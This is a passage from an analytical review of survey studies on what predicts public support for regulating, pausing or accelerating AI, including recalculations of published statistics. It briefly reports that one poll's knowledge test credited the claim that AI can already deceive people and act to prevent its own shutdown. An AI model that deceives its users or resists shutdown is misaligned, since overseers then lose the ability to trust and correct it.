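Comparing the computing students with the public gives a rough test of whether techno-skepticism itself affects support for regulation. The students were about half a standard deviation less techno-skeptical, so they should have wanted less regulation if techno-skepticism strongly increased support for it. But average support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale, and the students supported careful management more than the public did, by 0.28 points. The students were also more liberal and about half a standard deviation less individualistic, which would have increased their support for regulation and could have hidden an effect of techno-skepticism.

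Zilinsky and Zeitzoff's findings seem to give the disposition hypothesis more support. In their DC Journal article, they write that views of technology predict positions on policies such as breaking up big technology companies and regulating AI better than partisanship does. They also report that general attitudes to technology help explain support for brain chip implants. Because implants are neither social media nor AI chatbots, this result suggests that the attitude extends to unfamiliar technologies.

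The article gives no coefficients, though, and partisanship is an easy rival to beat. Suppose two parties are equal in size, and 76% of one and 54% of the other favor a policy. This is the gap that AP-NORC found between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is developing too quickly. The correlation between party and support would be

0.22 × 0.50 / √(0.65 × 0.35) ≈ 0.23,

so party would explain about 5% of the variance. Another predictor could do better than that and still leave more than 90% unexplained.

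Deciding between the two hypotheses requires comparing techno-optimism with people's beliefs about AI as predictors, rather than with partisanship. But Zilinsky and Zeitzoff included those beliefs in their scale.

*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) has a general measure closer to techno-optimism, the belief that scientific and technological development is good for society. It uses this measure to predict support for developing AI, not for regulating it.

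### Expecting AI to be useful

Cremaschi and colleagues found that Germans' expectations of AI's benefits barely predicted whether they wanted legal rules for it. The polling institute FORSA interviewed a random sample of 1,506 people for the German government's press office between June 26 and 28, 2023. Among other questions, it asked whether AI would make everyday life easier, whether AI was a risk or an opportunity, and whether there should be legal requirements for AI.

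Cremaschi and colleagues analyzed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables help predict which others. A computer searched for the set of arrows that best fitted the data without making the model too complicated. The researchers repeated the search on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and combined the results. They ruled out some arrows in advance, such as those that would have an opinion about AI influence someone's age.

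Cremaschi and colleagues then calculated how much each variable contributed to the others. The belief that AI will make life easier accounted for 49.6% of the variance in whether people saw AI as a risk, an opportunity or both, but 0.0% of the variance in support for legal requirements. They call this belief "techno-optimism", but it is specific to AI, because a person could hold it about AI and no other technology. The 0.0% is therefore evidence about the belief hypothesis, and the study can't show whether general techno-optimism matters.

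The percentages also need correcting before anyone compares them with *R²* from other studies. Cremaschi and colleagues define them as

variance of the average outcome across the predictor's values / total variance of the outcome,

which is the same as *R²* for a single predictor with separate categories. But the other figures they publish don't agree with this definition. According to their tables, support for legal requirements varied with people's view of the European Union's planned AI rules as follows:

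| View of the EU's rules | Share of people | Want legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 31.8% | 93.4% |
| Appropriate | 48.9% | 92.2% |
| Too strict | 11.4% | 72.9% |
| Don't know | 7.9% | 87.6% |

The variance between these four groups is about 0.0040. When 90% of people give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, the total variance is 0.90 × 0.10 ≈ 0.090. Views of the EU's rules therefore explain about 4.5% of the variance in support, compared with the published figure of 32.9%. The published percentages are probably shares of the variance in the model's predictions, which leaves out the variation the model can't predict. If so, the whole model explains only about 14% of the variance in people's answers.

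The same recalculation shrinks the other large percentages:

| Predictor | Outcome | Published share | Approximate share of variance in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make life easier | Sees AI as an opportunity | 49.6% | 15% |
| AI will make life easier | Wants legal requirements | 0.0% | 0% |
| Fears AI will become uncontrollable | Thinks EU rules not strict enough | 87.7% | 9% |
| Fears AI will become uncontrollable | Wants legal requirements | 0.4% | Less than 0.1% |

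(The published shares in the first and third rows cover all the possible answers to the question, while the recalculated ones are for the single answer named.)

After the correction, expecting AI to be useful still predicts fairly well how people see AI, but still doesn't predict whether they want rules for it. In the model, about 90% of people who strongly agree that AI will make life easier want legal requirements, as do about 90% of those who strongly disagree.

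That near-zero result is still weaker evidence than it looks, because at most about 150 of the 1,506 respondents opposed legal requirements. The network has no direct link from the belief that AI is useful to support for legal requirements. The belief can affect support only through other variables, mainly by reducing fear of losing control, which affects views of the EU's rules, which in turn affect support. Each of these links is modest, so their combined effect is close to zero. With so few opponents, the search that built the network could easily have missed a direct link of moderate size.

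The American results are similar, however, and don't depend on a yes-or-no question. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey, expecting to benefit from AI predicted much greater support for using it, but had much less effect on support for managing or regulating it. Both surveys are old by the standards of AI. In 2021, only about 45% of Americans thought AI would benefit them personally, and few had strong opinions about this.

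### Seeing AI as a risk

Perceived risk predicts support for regulation in the newest survey. Lundgren and Tallberg questioned at least 2,000 adults in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, using online panels with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The average was 5.28 (standard deviation 1.63).

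The study measured perceived risk with one question, on whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society. Answers ran from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). The regression compared people who leaned toward risk (5 to 7) and people at the midpoint (4) with people who leaned toward opportunity (1 to 3). It controlled for country, demographics, ideology, trust and knowledge of AI.

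| Compared with | Group | Difference in support | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who see AI as an opportunity | See AI as a risk | 0.634 | 0.074 |
| People who see AI as an opportunity | Midpoint | −0.212 | 0.071 |
| Political center | Left | 0.088 | 0.058 |
| Political center | Right | −0.044 | 0.068 |
| Low trust in technology companies | High trust | 0.133 | 0.080 |
| Low knowledge of AI | High knowledge | 0.257 | 0.047 |

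People who saw AI as a risk were about 0.39 standard deviations more supportive of regulation than similar people who saw it as an opportunity. This difference is more than eight times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance. The differences by ideology and by trust in technology companies are small enough to be due to chance.

Support doesn't rise steadily with perceived risk, though. It is lowest among people at the midpoint, who rate AI as neither a risk nor an opportunity. Many of them may have no strong opinion about AI, or tend to choose the middle of any scale. That is more likely than their being torn between great hopes and great fears, which should have made them keen on rules. People who tend to choose the middle would also answer "neither agree nor disagree" on regulation, which would pull the group's average down toward 4. Lundgren and Tallberg's second analysis,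 which counted only answers of 5 or above as support, fits this explanation. The odds of support were about half as high at the midpoint as among people who saw an opportunity.

This dip makes a simple correlation misleading, because a correlation measures only the straight-line part of a relationship. Perceived risk correlated only 0.11 with support for regulation, an *R²* of 1.2%. If half of the respondents saw AI as an opportunity, 20% were at the midpoint and 30% saw a risk, the differences in the table would explain about 4% of the variance. Either way, most of the variation in support must come from something else. The whole regression, including differences between countries, has an *R²* of 14.9%.

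Random error lowers the measured correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation, since each was measured with a single question and 39% of respondents failed an attention check. If each question had a reliability of 0.60, the true correlation would be about 0.18 instead of 0.11. That is still weak for a belief that is central to the belief hypothesis. Agreement bias shouldn't have inflated the 0.11 figure, since the risk question doesn't ask people to agree or disagree. It may have inflated the 0.23 correlation between support for regulation and support for international cooperation, since those two questions were next to each other and used the same agree-disagree scale.

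The German survey suggests that fear of AI affects how strict people want rules to be more than whether they want any. Among people who strongly agreed that AI would become uncontrollable, 47.8% thought the EU's rules weren't strict enough, compared with 16.5% of those who strongly disagreed. But the two groups hardly differed on whether there should be legal requirements at all. Cremaschi and colleagues' tables imply support of about 91% and 88%, respectively. Asking only the yes-or-no question would have made fear of losing control look irrelevant to regulation.

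People's views of the EU's rules may not have been very firm. About 77% of respondents had not heard of the rules, but only 8% answered "don't know" when asked their opinion. Unless the interviewers explained the rules in some detail, many people must have judged them by their general feelings about AI. Techno-optimism might predict opinions well on this kind of question, but the survey did not measure it.

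Lundgren and Tallberg also showed each respondent nine pairs of proposed rules and asked them to pick one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or strengthen technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Who wrote the rules and whether they applied nationally or internationally each changed the likelihood by only about 3 points.

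People had a stronger preference for safety over innovation if they saw AI as a risk, thought its consequences were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. As in the German survey, beliefs about risk mattered more once the question went beyond whether AI should have rules. This was clearest for unpredictability. People who found AI less predictable were slightly less likely to agree that it requires regulation (a correlation of −0.07), but more likely to choose safety over innovation.

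### Politics, education and knowledge

Ideology predicted support in the older surveys but not in the newest one. In the German survey, 94.4% of people who intended to vote for left-wing parties wanted legal requirements, compared with 87.6% of right-wing voters and 83.9% of everyone else. In the US in 2021, more conservative people were less supportive of both government regulation and the use of AI.

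Lundgren and Tallberg's estimate for ideology doesn't show that AI regulation has stopped being a political issue. The estimate is an average over seven countries, and ideology could push opinion in different directions in different countries. They measured ideology with questions on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibility for people, which may divide Americans along different lines than Indians or Chinese. Their question about regulation also didn't mention the government, while the 2021 American question did. Conservatives who object to government regulation may still agree that AI needs some kind of regulation.

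Education and income had effects about as large as perceived risk did. Highly educated people scored 0.661 higher on support for regulation than people with little education, and people with high incomes scored 0.623 higher than people with low incomes. People over 65 scored 0.601 higher than those under 35. People who correctly answered all three factual questions about AI also supported regulation more.

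Careless answers could explain some of these gaps. Because average support is well above the midpoint, people who answer at random will seem less supportive than people who read the question. If people with less education were more likely to click through the survey without reading, the estimated effect of education would be too large. The differences between countries don't consistently fit this explanation. India had the highest failure rate on the attention check (52.6%) and the lowest average support (4.77), but South Africa had the lowest failure rate (28.5%) and the second-lowest support.

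Education and income can hide a relationship between optimism and opposition to regulation. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey, city dwellers, people with higher incomes and people in analytical jobs expected more personal benefit from AI and were more supportive of its use. They were also more likely to want it managed and regulated. Optimists might be somewhat less supportive of regulation than other people with the same education and income. But if richer and more educated people are both more optimistic and more supportive of regulation, the two tendencies could cancel out in the whole sample. A study that reported only the simple correlation would then find no relationship, so comparisons of techno-optimism with AI beliefs need to control for social position.

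### Why enthusiasts want rules

Public support for AI has coexisted with support for regulating it for as long as pollsters have asked about both. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that more Americans supported developing AI than opposed it, and that an overwhelming majority wanted it carefully managed. In the more recent Annenberg poll, 43% of strong AI optimists thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a smaller share than among all respondents.

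In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, the typical person who sees AI as an opportunity also wants it regulated. Average support for regulation was 5.28, and people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.634 higher than similar people who saw it as an opportunity. Even if everyone else in the sample had seen AI as a risk, the opportunity group's adjusted average would have been above 4.6, which is on the side of agreement. The opportunity group was also more supportive than people at the midpoint between risk and opportunity.

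This is less puzzling if we consider what a person has to believe to support a rule. Suppose someone expects AI to bring benefits worth *B* and harms worth *H*. A rule would prevent a share *e* of the harms, at the cost of a share *c* of the benefits. The rule is worth having if

*e* × *H* > *c* × *B*.

A techno-optimist might put AI's benefits at 100 and its harms at 20. She should support a safety test that prevents 30% of the harms and loses 2% of the benefits, since it would prevent 6 units of harm and lose 2 of benefit. A pessimist might put the benefits at 20 and the harms at 100. If he agrees about what the test would do, he should support it too, since it would prevent 30 units of harm and lose 0.4 of benefit. But if he thinks companies will get around any rule, he expects the test to prevent no harm and has no reason to support it.

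Now suppose the test takes so long that 10% of the benefits are lost. The optimist would lose 10 and save only 6, so she should oppose it. The pessimist who believes in the test would lose only 2 and save 30, so he should still support it. Optimism therefore affects whether these two people support the slower test, but not the quicker one.

This may be why the surveys find such weak relationships. "AI requires regulation" and "Should there be legal requirements for AI?" don't mention any drawbacks, so people are free to imagine a rule that has very few. Techno-optimism and perceived risk should both predict opinions better if the question describes a rule with serious drawbacks. Lundgren and Tallberg partly did this by having respondents choose between safety and innovation, but both options were kinds of regulation, and respondents could not choose to have none.

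None of the studies asked directly how much harm a rule would prevent or how much benefit would be lost, although both beliefs are part of the calculation. The German question about whether the EU's rules were too strict comes closest, but it can't explain much about support for regulation, because someone who thinks a set of rules is too strict has already said that they want less regulation.

Enthusiasts may also have a different kind of regulation in mind. China had the highest average support for regulation of the seven countries, at 5.59, and its people were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity. Yet a safety aim made Chinese respondents only 1.3 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, which could be due to chance. In the UK, where support for regulation was almost as high, a safety aim made respondents 22.2 points more likely to choose one. To many people in China,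 regulating AI may mean guiding its growth as much as restricting it. Some of China's high average may reflect how people there use rating scales, since they also rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did. But a habit of giving high ratings can't affect which of two proposals they choose.

Some reasons for supporting AI regulation have little to do with whether AI is good or dangerous overall. *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences* (König, Wurster and Siewert, 2023) studied Germans' support for regulating AI's transparency and its effects on the environment. An AI enthusiast might still want AI systems to use less electricity. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (Heinrich and Witko, 2025) argues that workers' views on regulation probably depend on both their own interests and their concern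 for society. A translator could think AI is wonderful for the world and still want a law that protects translators. Her high techno-optimism score would wrongly suggest that she opposes regulation.

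## What predicts support for pausing or speeding up AI

Techno-optimism should matter more for views on a pause than for views on regulation, because a pause gives up or delays some of AI's benefits. A policy that prevents a share *e* of AI's expected harms *H* and loses a share *c* of its expected benefits *B* is worth having if *e* × *H* > *c* × *B*, which is the same as

*H* / *B* > *c* / *e*.

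If a safety test would prevent 30% of AI's harms and lose 2% of its benefits, anyone who expects the harms to be at least a fifteenth as large as the benefits should support it. That probably includes most optimists. If a five-year pause would prevent 60% of the harms and lose 20% of the benefits, people should support it only if they expect the harms to be at least a third as large as the benefits. Someone who puts the benefits at 100 and the harms at 20 should therefore support the test and oppose the pause. People are likely to disagree more about whether the harms exceed a third of the benefits than about whether they exceed a fifteenth, so views on the pause should depend more on optimism than views on the test.

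However, *B* is the benefit a person expects from AI, not from technology in general. Flanders and Nungsari did find that general optimism about science and technology predicts judging AI good for humanity. The relationship was strongest in the countries they call secular and emancipative, so techno-optimism may predict views on a pause better there than elsewhere, though they have no data on those views.

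People may also disagree about how much a delay matters. A healthy 20-year-old may think a cure arriving five years late is nearly as good as one arriving on time, while a 70-year-old with the disease may not live to receive it. They could be equally optimistic about technology and still disagree about whether to pause AI or speed it up.

No published survey on pausing, banning or accelerating AI appears to use a validated scale of general attitudes to technology and also measure beliefs about AI's capabilities and risks. Existing studies therefore test parts of the argument separately.

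### Slowdowns and bans

The most detailed results come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, a US research group. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers that 1,099 US adults gave between May and July 2023. It averaged three items on slowing AI down, which measured support for public campaigns, support for government regulation that slows AI, and opposition to such regulation (reverse-scored). Three more items covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 4.79 for a slowdown and 4.71 for bans.

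Perceived risk was the average of four items, on whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, other Americans or future generations. The researchers first predicted policy views from background variables, then added trust in governments, AI companies and AI systems, and finally perceived risk.

| Predictors | *R²* for slowdown | *R²* for bans |
|---|---|---|
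| Background variables | 8% | 6% |
| Background and trust | 28% | 20% |
| Background, trust and perceived risk | 46% | 46% |
| Perceived risk alone (from its correlations) | 36% | 41% |

The last row shows that the order in which variables are added matters. Perceived risk seems to explain an additional 18 percentage points of the variation in support for a slowdown when it is added last, but it explains 36% by itself. Trust and background variables together add only 10 points to that 36%, and for bans they add only about 5 points to what perceived risk explains. Perceived risk predicts these views far better than it predicted agreement that AI requires regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries, where it explained about 1%. Part of the difference may come from the questions, because four questions measure risk better than one does and a slowdown is more contentious than regulation.

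Agreement bias could also have strengthened the link between risk and support for bans, because all four risk items and all three ban items are worded in the same direction. The bias was small on average. A consistent person's scores for supporting and opposing the same regulation should add up to 8, and the average total was 8.30. But some people may have agreed much more readily than others. That would explain why risk was more closely related to support for bans (a correlation of 0.64) than to support for a slowdown (0.60), since the slowdown score includes a reversed item.

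Bullock and colleagues measured trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI, but not techno-optimism. Trust, the closest measure in their data, correlated −0.43 with perceived risk and −0.46 with support for a slowdown. These correlations imply that trust and perceived risk together would explain about 5 percentage points more of the variance in support for a slowdown than risk alone. If techno-optimism had the same correlation with risk but correlated only −0.30 with support for a slowdown, it would add about 0.2 points. A general attitude to technology would therefore have to predict views on a slowdown about as well as trust in AI does to add much.

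Favorable views of AI predicted opposition to a slowdown better than opposition to bans, the opposite of what we would expect if optimism mattered more when people had to give up more benefits. Trust in AI correlated −0.38 with support for bans, and trust in AI companies correlated −0.26, compared with −0.41 for a slowdown. The bans are stricter, but they apply to technologies that most respondents had never used. A ban on sentient robots would take away nothing that someone who likes her chatbot has now, whereas a general slowdown might delay the chatbot's next version.

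People who trusted governments more were generally less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28, with trust measured by a single item). Trust in governments predicted greater support for a slowdown only among people with similar trust in companies and AI systems. The overall correlation was negative because people who trusted governments also tended to trust companies and AI systems.

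The share of people who say AI is developing too fast has risen since 2023. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of respondents that year thought AI was developing too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% said "too fast" in an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026. The real rise may be smaller than 22 points, because 19% of the AIMS respondents were uncertain, and leaving them out raises the 2023 figure to 60%. Even an 11-point rise in three years would be hard to attribute to a stable disposition.

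### Precaution and freedom to innovate

Some people may have a general stance on how much we should know about a new technology before using it. Under the *precautionary principle*, developers should hold back until they are reasonably sure it is safe, while under what its supporters call the *innovation principle*, developers should be free to proceed with as few rules as possible. A techno-optimist could hold either view, since she might expect technology to do good because people test it first.

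In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen tried to measure both principles among 1,330 US adults in May 2024. For precaution, respondents rated how much they agreed that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise "before releasing more AI applications". For innovation, they rated how much they agreed that "the innovators of Silicon Valley" should be free to innovate while planning intelligently for AI's side effects. Both statements are about AI, so neither measures a general stance.

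A third question came closer to measuring techno-optimism. Respondents placed themselves between the view that science can overcome almost any problem and the view that it replaces old problems with new ones. The question still seems to measure belief in a technical fix more than techno-optimism, because someone can think science has done enormous good without thinking it can solve nearly everything.

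The researchers used all three answers to predict four outcomes, each scored from 1 to 7. Two were overall judgments of whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and whether its effects will be positive or negative. The third was support for developing AI further, and the fourth was concern about eight possible uses or effects of AI, such as faked election videos and robots that teach kindergarten. The table shows how much concern and support changed with a one-point rise in each answer, holding the other answers and background variables constant.

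| Answer | Concern about AI | Support for developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Science overcomes problems | −0.17 | 0.22 |
| Understand all problems first | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Let Silicon Valley innovate | −0.17 | 0.38 |

People who favored precaution were more worried about AI but only slightly less supportive of developing it. Compared with people who completely disagreed with the precaution statement, those who completely agreed (six points higher on the scale) were predicted to be 1.3 points more concerned and 0.4 points less supportive of development.

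The relationship between the innovation statement and support for development is less informative, because letting companies innovate with AI is close to developing it further. It would make more sense to treat both the innovation and precaution statements as outcomes, because the innovation statement is a mild form of acceleration, and a strict reading of the precaution statement would halt new releases indefinitely, since nobody can understand every future problem. The general question about science could then serve as a predictor. Palm and colleagues report that this question predicts concern about AI and support for developing it, but they don't report how well it predicts agreement with the two statements.

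### Expected winners and losers

People's views on slowing AI may depend more on who they expect to benefit than on how much benefit they expect. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues studied these beliefs in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a preprint based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. According to Caltech, YouGov ran the survey in November 2023 and asked respondents whether they expected AI to replace or complement workers, raise or lower wages, and increase or decrease hiring. It also asked about prices and product quality.

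The researchers used *latent class analysis*, which groups people by their whole pattern of answers. For example, two people may both expect job losses, but one also expects lower prices while the other expects only the companies to gain. A latent class model can separate these two people even if their average scores are the same.

Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that the model sorted people into four classes. People in the most favorable class expected AI to help workers do their jobs and give consumers cheaper and better products. People in the most threatened class expected companies to replace workers' skills to save money, and consumers to suffer as well. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job loss, which might include heavy regulation of businesses or bans on certain automated systems. More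 optimistic people preferred to help workers adapt, such as through retraining, education or financial help with changing industries.

This result favors the belief hypothesis, since the classes were based on beliefs about how AI would affect particular groups. It also shows that optimists may want a different kind of government action rather than less. But delaying job loss differs from pausing AI development. A government could ban companies from replacing call-center staff with AI while letting laboratories train more powerful models, or it could halt training while letting companies automate with existing models.

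Techno-optimism could still influence which class people fall into. Someone who generally expects technology to turn out well may, without better information, assume that AI will complement workers. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues found that voters' beliefs already differed along party lines, so political loyalties may have shaped them too. They ran their survey only a year after ChatGPT's release, when few people had seen AI change their own workplace. The beliefs of people who have seen such changes might depend less on techno-optimism or political loyalty.

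### People who know more about AI

If beliefs about AI drive views on a pause, people who know what AI can do should hold different views from those who don't. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a poll of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology. It tested respondents on which of 16 things AI could already do. The high-knowledge group got at least 12 right, and the low-knowledge group got seven or fewer.

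The high-knowledge group saw more reasons both for and against advanced AI. In that group, 91% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, compared with 68% of the low-knowledge group. But 79% also thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop AI far beyond human ability, compared with 48% of the low-knowledge group. Believing that AI is powerful apparently raises both *B* and *H*, so we cannot tell whether someone should support a pause just from how capable she thinks AI is.

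Part of this pattern comes from the test, which gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who readily believes bad things about AI would get those questions right without knowing much, and would also rate the risks as more serious.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that respondents who knew more about AI preferred testing like that for medicines to an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The pause was the second most popular approach in the low-knowledge group but was not among the top three in the high-knowledge group. These rankings don't show which group supported a pause more. In the whole sample, 64% supported one.

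People who work on AI were the most open to developing it without restrictions, at 52%. But the approach they most supported was slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 4% of them must have supported both. A poll of 2,000 adults can't have included many AI workers, and some people may have exaggerated their expertise. People who work on AI also usually earn money from it, so even an accurate figure wouldn't show that knowledge or optimism caused their views.

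Some of the people who build AI want the means to slow it down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Techno-optimism alone would probably have predicted the opposite, since people who choose to build a technology presumably tend to think well of technology. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey, computing students were less techno-skeptical than the public.

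Nobody measured the signatories' techno-optimism, and the number of signatures does not show what share of AI workers agreed. The signatories asked for the ability to control the pace of AI, which someone could support as insurance while hoping never to use it. The letter is therefore good evidence that some people close to AI want a way to slow it, but we can't infer much from it about how that wish relates to general optimism.

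*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares the views of about 250 AI researchers and about 360 members of the public on whether governments should encourage or discourage AI that has experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 to 2, the researchers opposed encouragement (−0.22) and opposed discouragement more strongly (−0.53). The public also opposed encouragement (−0.47) but mildly favored discouragement (0.30). Many researchers seem to want governments to stay out of the matter, which doesn't mean they want this kind of AI sooner.

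### Forecasters who disagreed about disaster

Even well-informed people who spend weeks discussing AI can disagree widely about its risks. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%.

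The participants looked for *cruxes*, nearer-term questions whose answers would change their forecasts most. The institute estimated that answering one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or one percentage point out of twenty. The answer should have closed much more of the gap if the groups had disagreed mainly about what AI would be able to do by 2030. Neither group moved much toward the other during the discussions.

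The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the skeptics saw a 30% chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. The forecasts were closer partly because this question covered more kinds of harm than the one about 2100. Still, with a forecast of 30%, the skeptics were hardly confident that technology would turn out well. They seem to have expected change to come more slowly than the concerned group did.

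Best of AI's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), a summary of a Vox article, adds that the groups disagreed about the burden of proof. A skeptic might think that predictions of unprecedented disaster need extraordinary evidence, while a concerned expert might think that anyone who wants to build something smarter than humans should have to show it is safe. This difference in general outlook is distinct from techno-optimism, because someone can admire technology and still put the burden of proof on its developers.

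The study therefore counts against a simple version of the belief hypothesis, in which people who agree on the near-term facts soon agree on the risk. It doesn't show that a disposition toward technology explains the remaining disagreement. The institute studied only 22 people, chose them because they disagreed, and measured their forecasts of risk rather than their views on a pause.

Later results suggest that near-term facts did have some bearing on the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute had recruited 169 superforecasters and experts for an earlier tournament in 2022, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters had given the AI advances that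 later happened an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried, underestimated it more. This comparison favors anyone who gives high probabilities, because it leaves out predicted advances that didn't happen.

By 2026, experts and superforecasters no longer differed much on when advanced AI would arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. These experts are not the concerned group from 2023, so the result can't show whether that group and the skeptics now agree. But if these experts and superforecasters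 still disagree about risk, the disagreement is unlikely to be about when such AI will arrive.

### Three reasons to want faster AI

People might want to speed up AI because they expect it to do good, because they dislike government rules on business, or because they want their country to beat China. Only the first reason is techno-optimism, although supporters of acceleration often have all three.

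Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed almost 6,200 US voters statements by well-known people without saying who made them. Three of the statements were in favor of AI. Toscano and Stone work for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes blocking state AI laws, but they tried to word their questions neutrally.

| Source | Argument | Agree | Disagree |
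|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Faster scientific progress through AI will greatly improve life | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks, adviser to President Trump | The US must help its companies win by removing red tape, and have the most AI infrastructure | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | AI may be the best thing civilization has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

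Altman's argument drew the most agreement, so more voters expect scientific benefits from AI than feel a duty to develop it. But a voter can agree with Altman without wanting AI to arrive sooner. Sacks's statement combines rivalry with deregulation, and the 35% who agreed may have supported only one of the two. Andreessen's statement has the most techno-optimistic tone, but it is only about AI.

Competition with China seems to have limited appeal when people have to weigh it against something else. In a February 2026 poll of 1,741 registered voters, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* found that respondents preferred rules even if the US might lose its lead. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 60% thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, well below the 83% for curing diseases. However, these figures are for all respondents, and rivalry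 could matter much more to the 5% in the institute's poll who wanted advanced AI "as quickly as possible".

Someone who wants to beat a rival may even support AI because it seems dangerous. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of military AI. Techno-optimism would predict the reverse. A person who thinks AI is a powerful weapon has a reason to want her own side to have it, even if she would prefer that nobody had it.

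Market ideology is hard to identify from party or left-right position. Conservatives in the 2023 AIMS data were slightly more supportive of bans than liberals and no different on a slowdown, which is surprising if being conservative means favoring free markets. Many conservatives also have traditional moral views, which may lead them to oppose sentient machines. Party positions have also changed. In the appendix to Zhang and Dafoe's older survey, published by GovAI, Democrats were 0.20 standard deviations more supportive of developing AI than similar Republicans. By autumn 2026, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The two surveys asked different questions, but techno-optimism and belief in markets should both be fairly stable, so the reversal looks more like a response to party leaders or events.

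A survey could separate the three reasons by asking about cases in which they lead to different answers.

| Question | Techno-optimist | Free-market supporter | Person worried about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the government fund faster progress in a technology where China isn't a rival? | Probably yes | No | No particular reason to |
| Should it abolish licenses for hairdressers? | No particular reason to | Yes | No particular reason to |
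| Should it pay for AI data centers? | Probably yes | No | Yes |
| Would you accept an AI pause if China also paused? | Less likely | No, if it requires new rules | More likely |

The last question works best as an experiment. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that China would join the pause and the other half that it wouldn't. Suppose support among people worried about China is 60% if China joins and 25% if it doesn't, while support among everyone else is 55% and 50%. China's participation then raises support by 35 points in the first group and 5 in the second, and the 30-point difference shows how much more rivalry matters to the worried group. If techno-optimists oppose the pause equally in both versions, they are more likely to be thinking of the benefits they would lose. Researchers should also tell respondents to assume that inspectors could confirm China's compliance,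 because otherwise someone who would accept a joint pause might refuse it for fear that China would cheat.

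## Testing whether dispositions or beliefs cause policy views

Different causes can produce the same correlations, so researchers learn more about what shapes policy views by changing one thing for a randomly chosen part of the sample and seeing what else changes.

### Four accounts of the same answers

Suppose Rosa tells an interviewer that technology does more good than harm, that AI is fairly safe, and that AI companies shouldn't need a license. She could have reached these answers in at least four ways.

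On the *disposition account*, Rosa has always expected technology to turn out well. She assumed AI would be safe too, so she sees no need for licenses.

On the *experience account*, she had no strong opinion of technology until an AI system helped her through a difficult year at work. That experience convinced her that AI was safe, and this belief turned her against licenses and made her think better of technology in general.

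On the *feeling account*, all three of her answers simply express her liking for AI. Psychologists call it the *affect heuristic* when people judge a thing's risks and benefits by whether they feel good or bad about it.

On the *justification account*, she opposed licenses first, perhaps because her party did, and then adopted beliefs that made her position look reasonable.

The accounts differ in what should happen if one thing about Rosa changes.

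| Account | Her techno-optimism rises | She learns that AI is riskier than she thought | She starts to dislike AI without learning anything new | She changes sides on licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | AI seems safer, and she opposes licenses more | She favors licenses, but her techno-optimism stays the same | Nothing else changes | Nothing else changes |
| Experience | Nothing else changes | She favors licenses and becomes less techno-optimistic | Nothing else changes | Nothing else changes |
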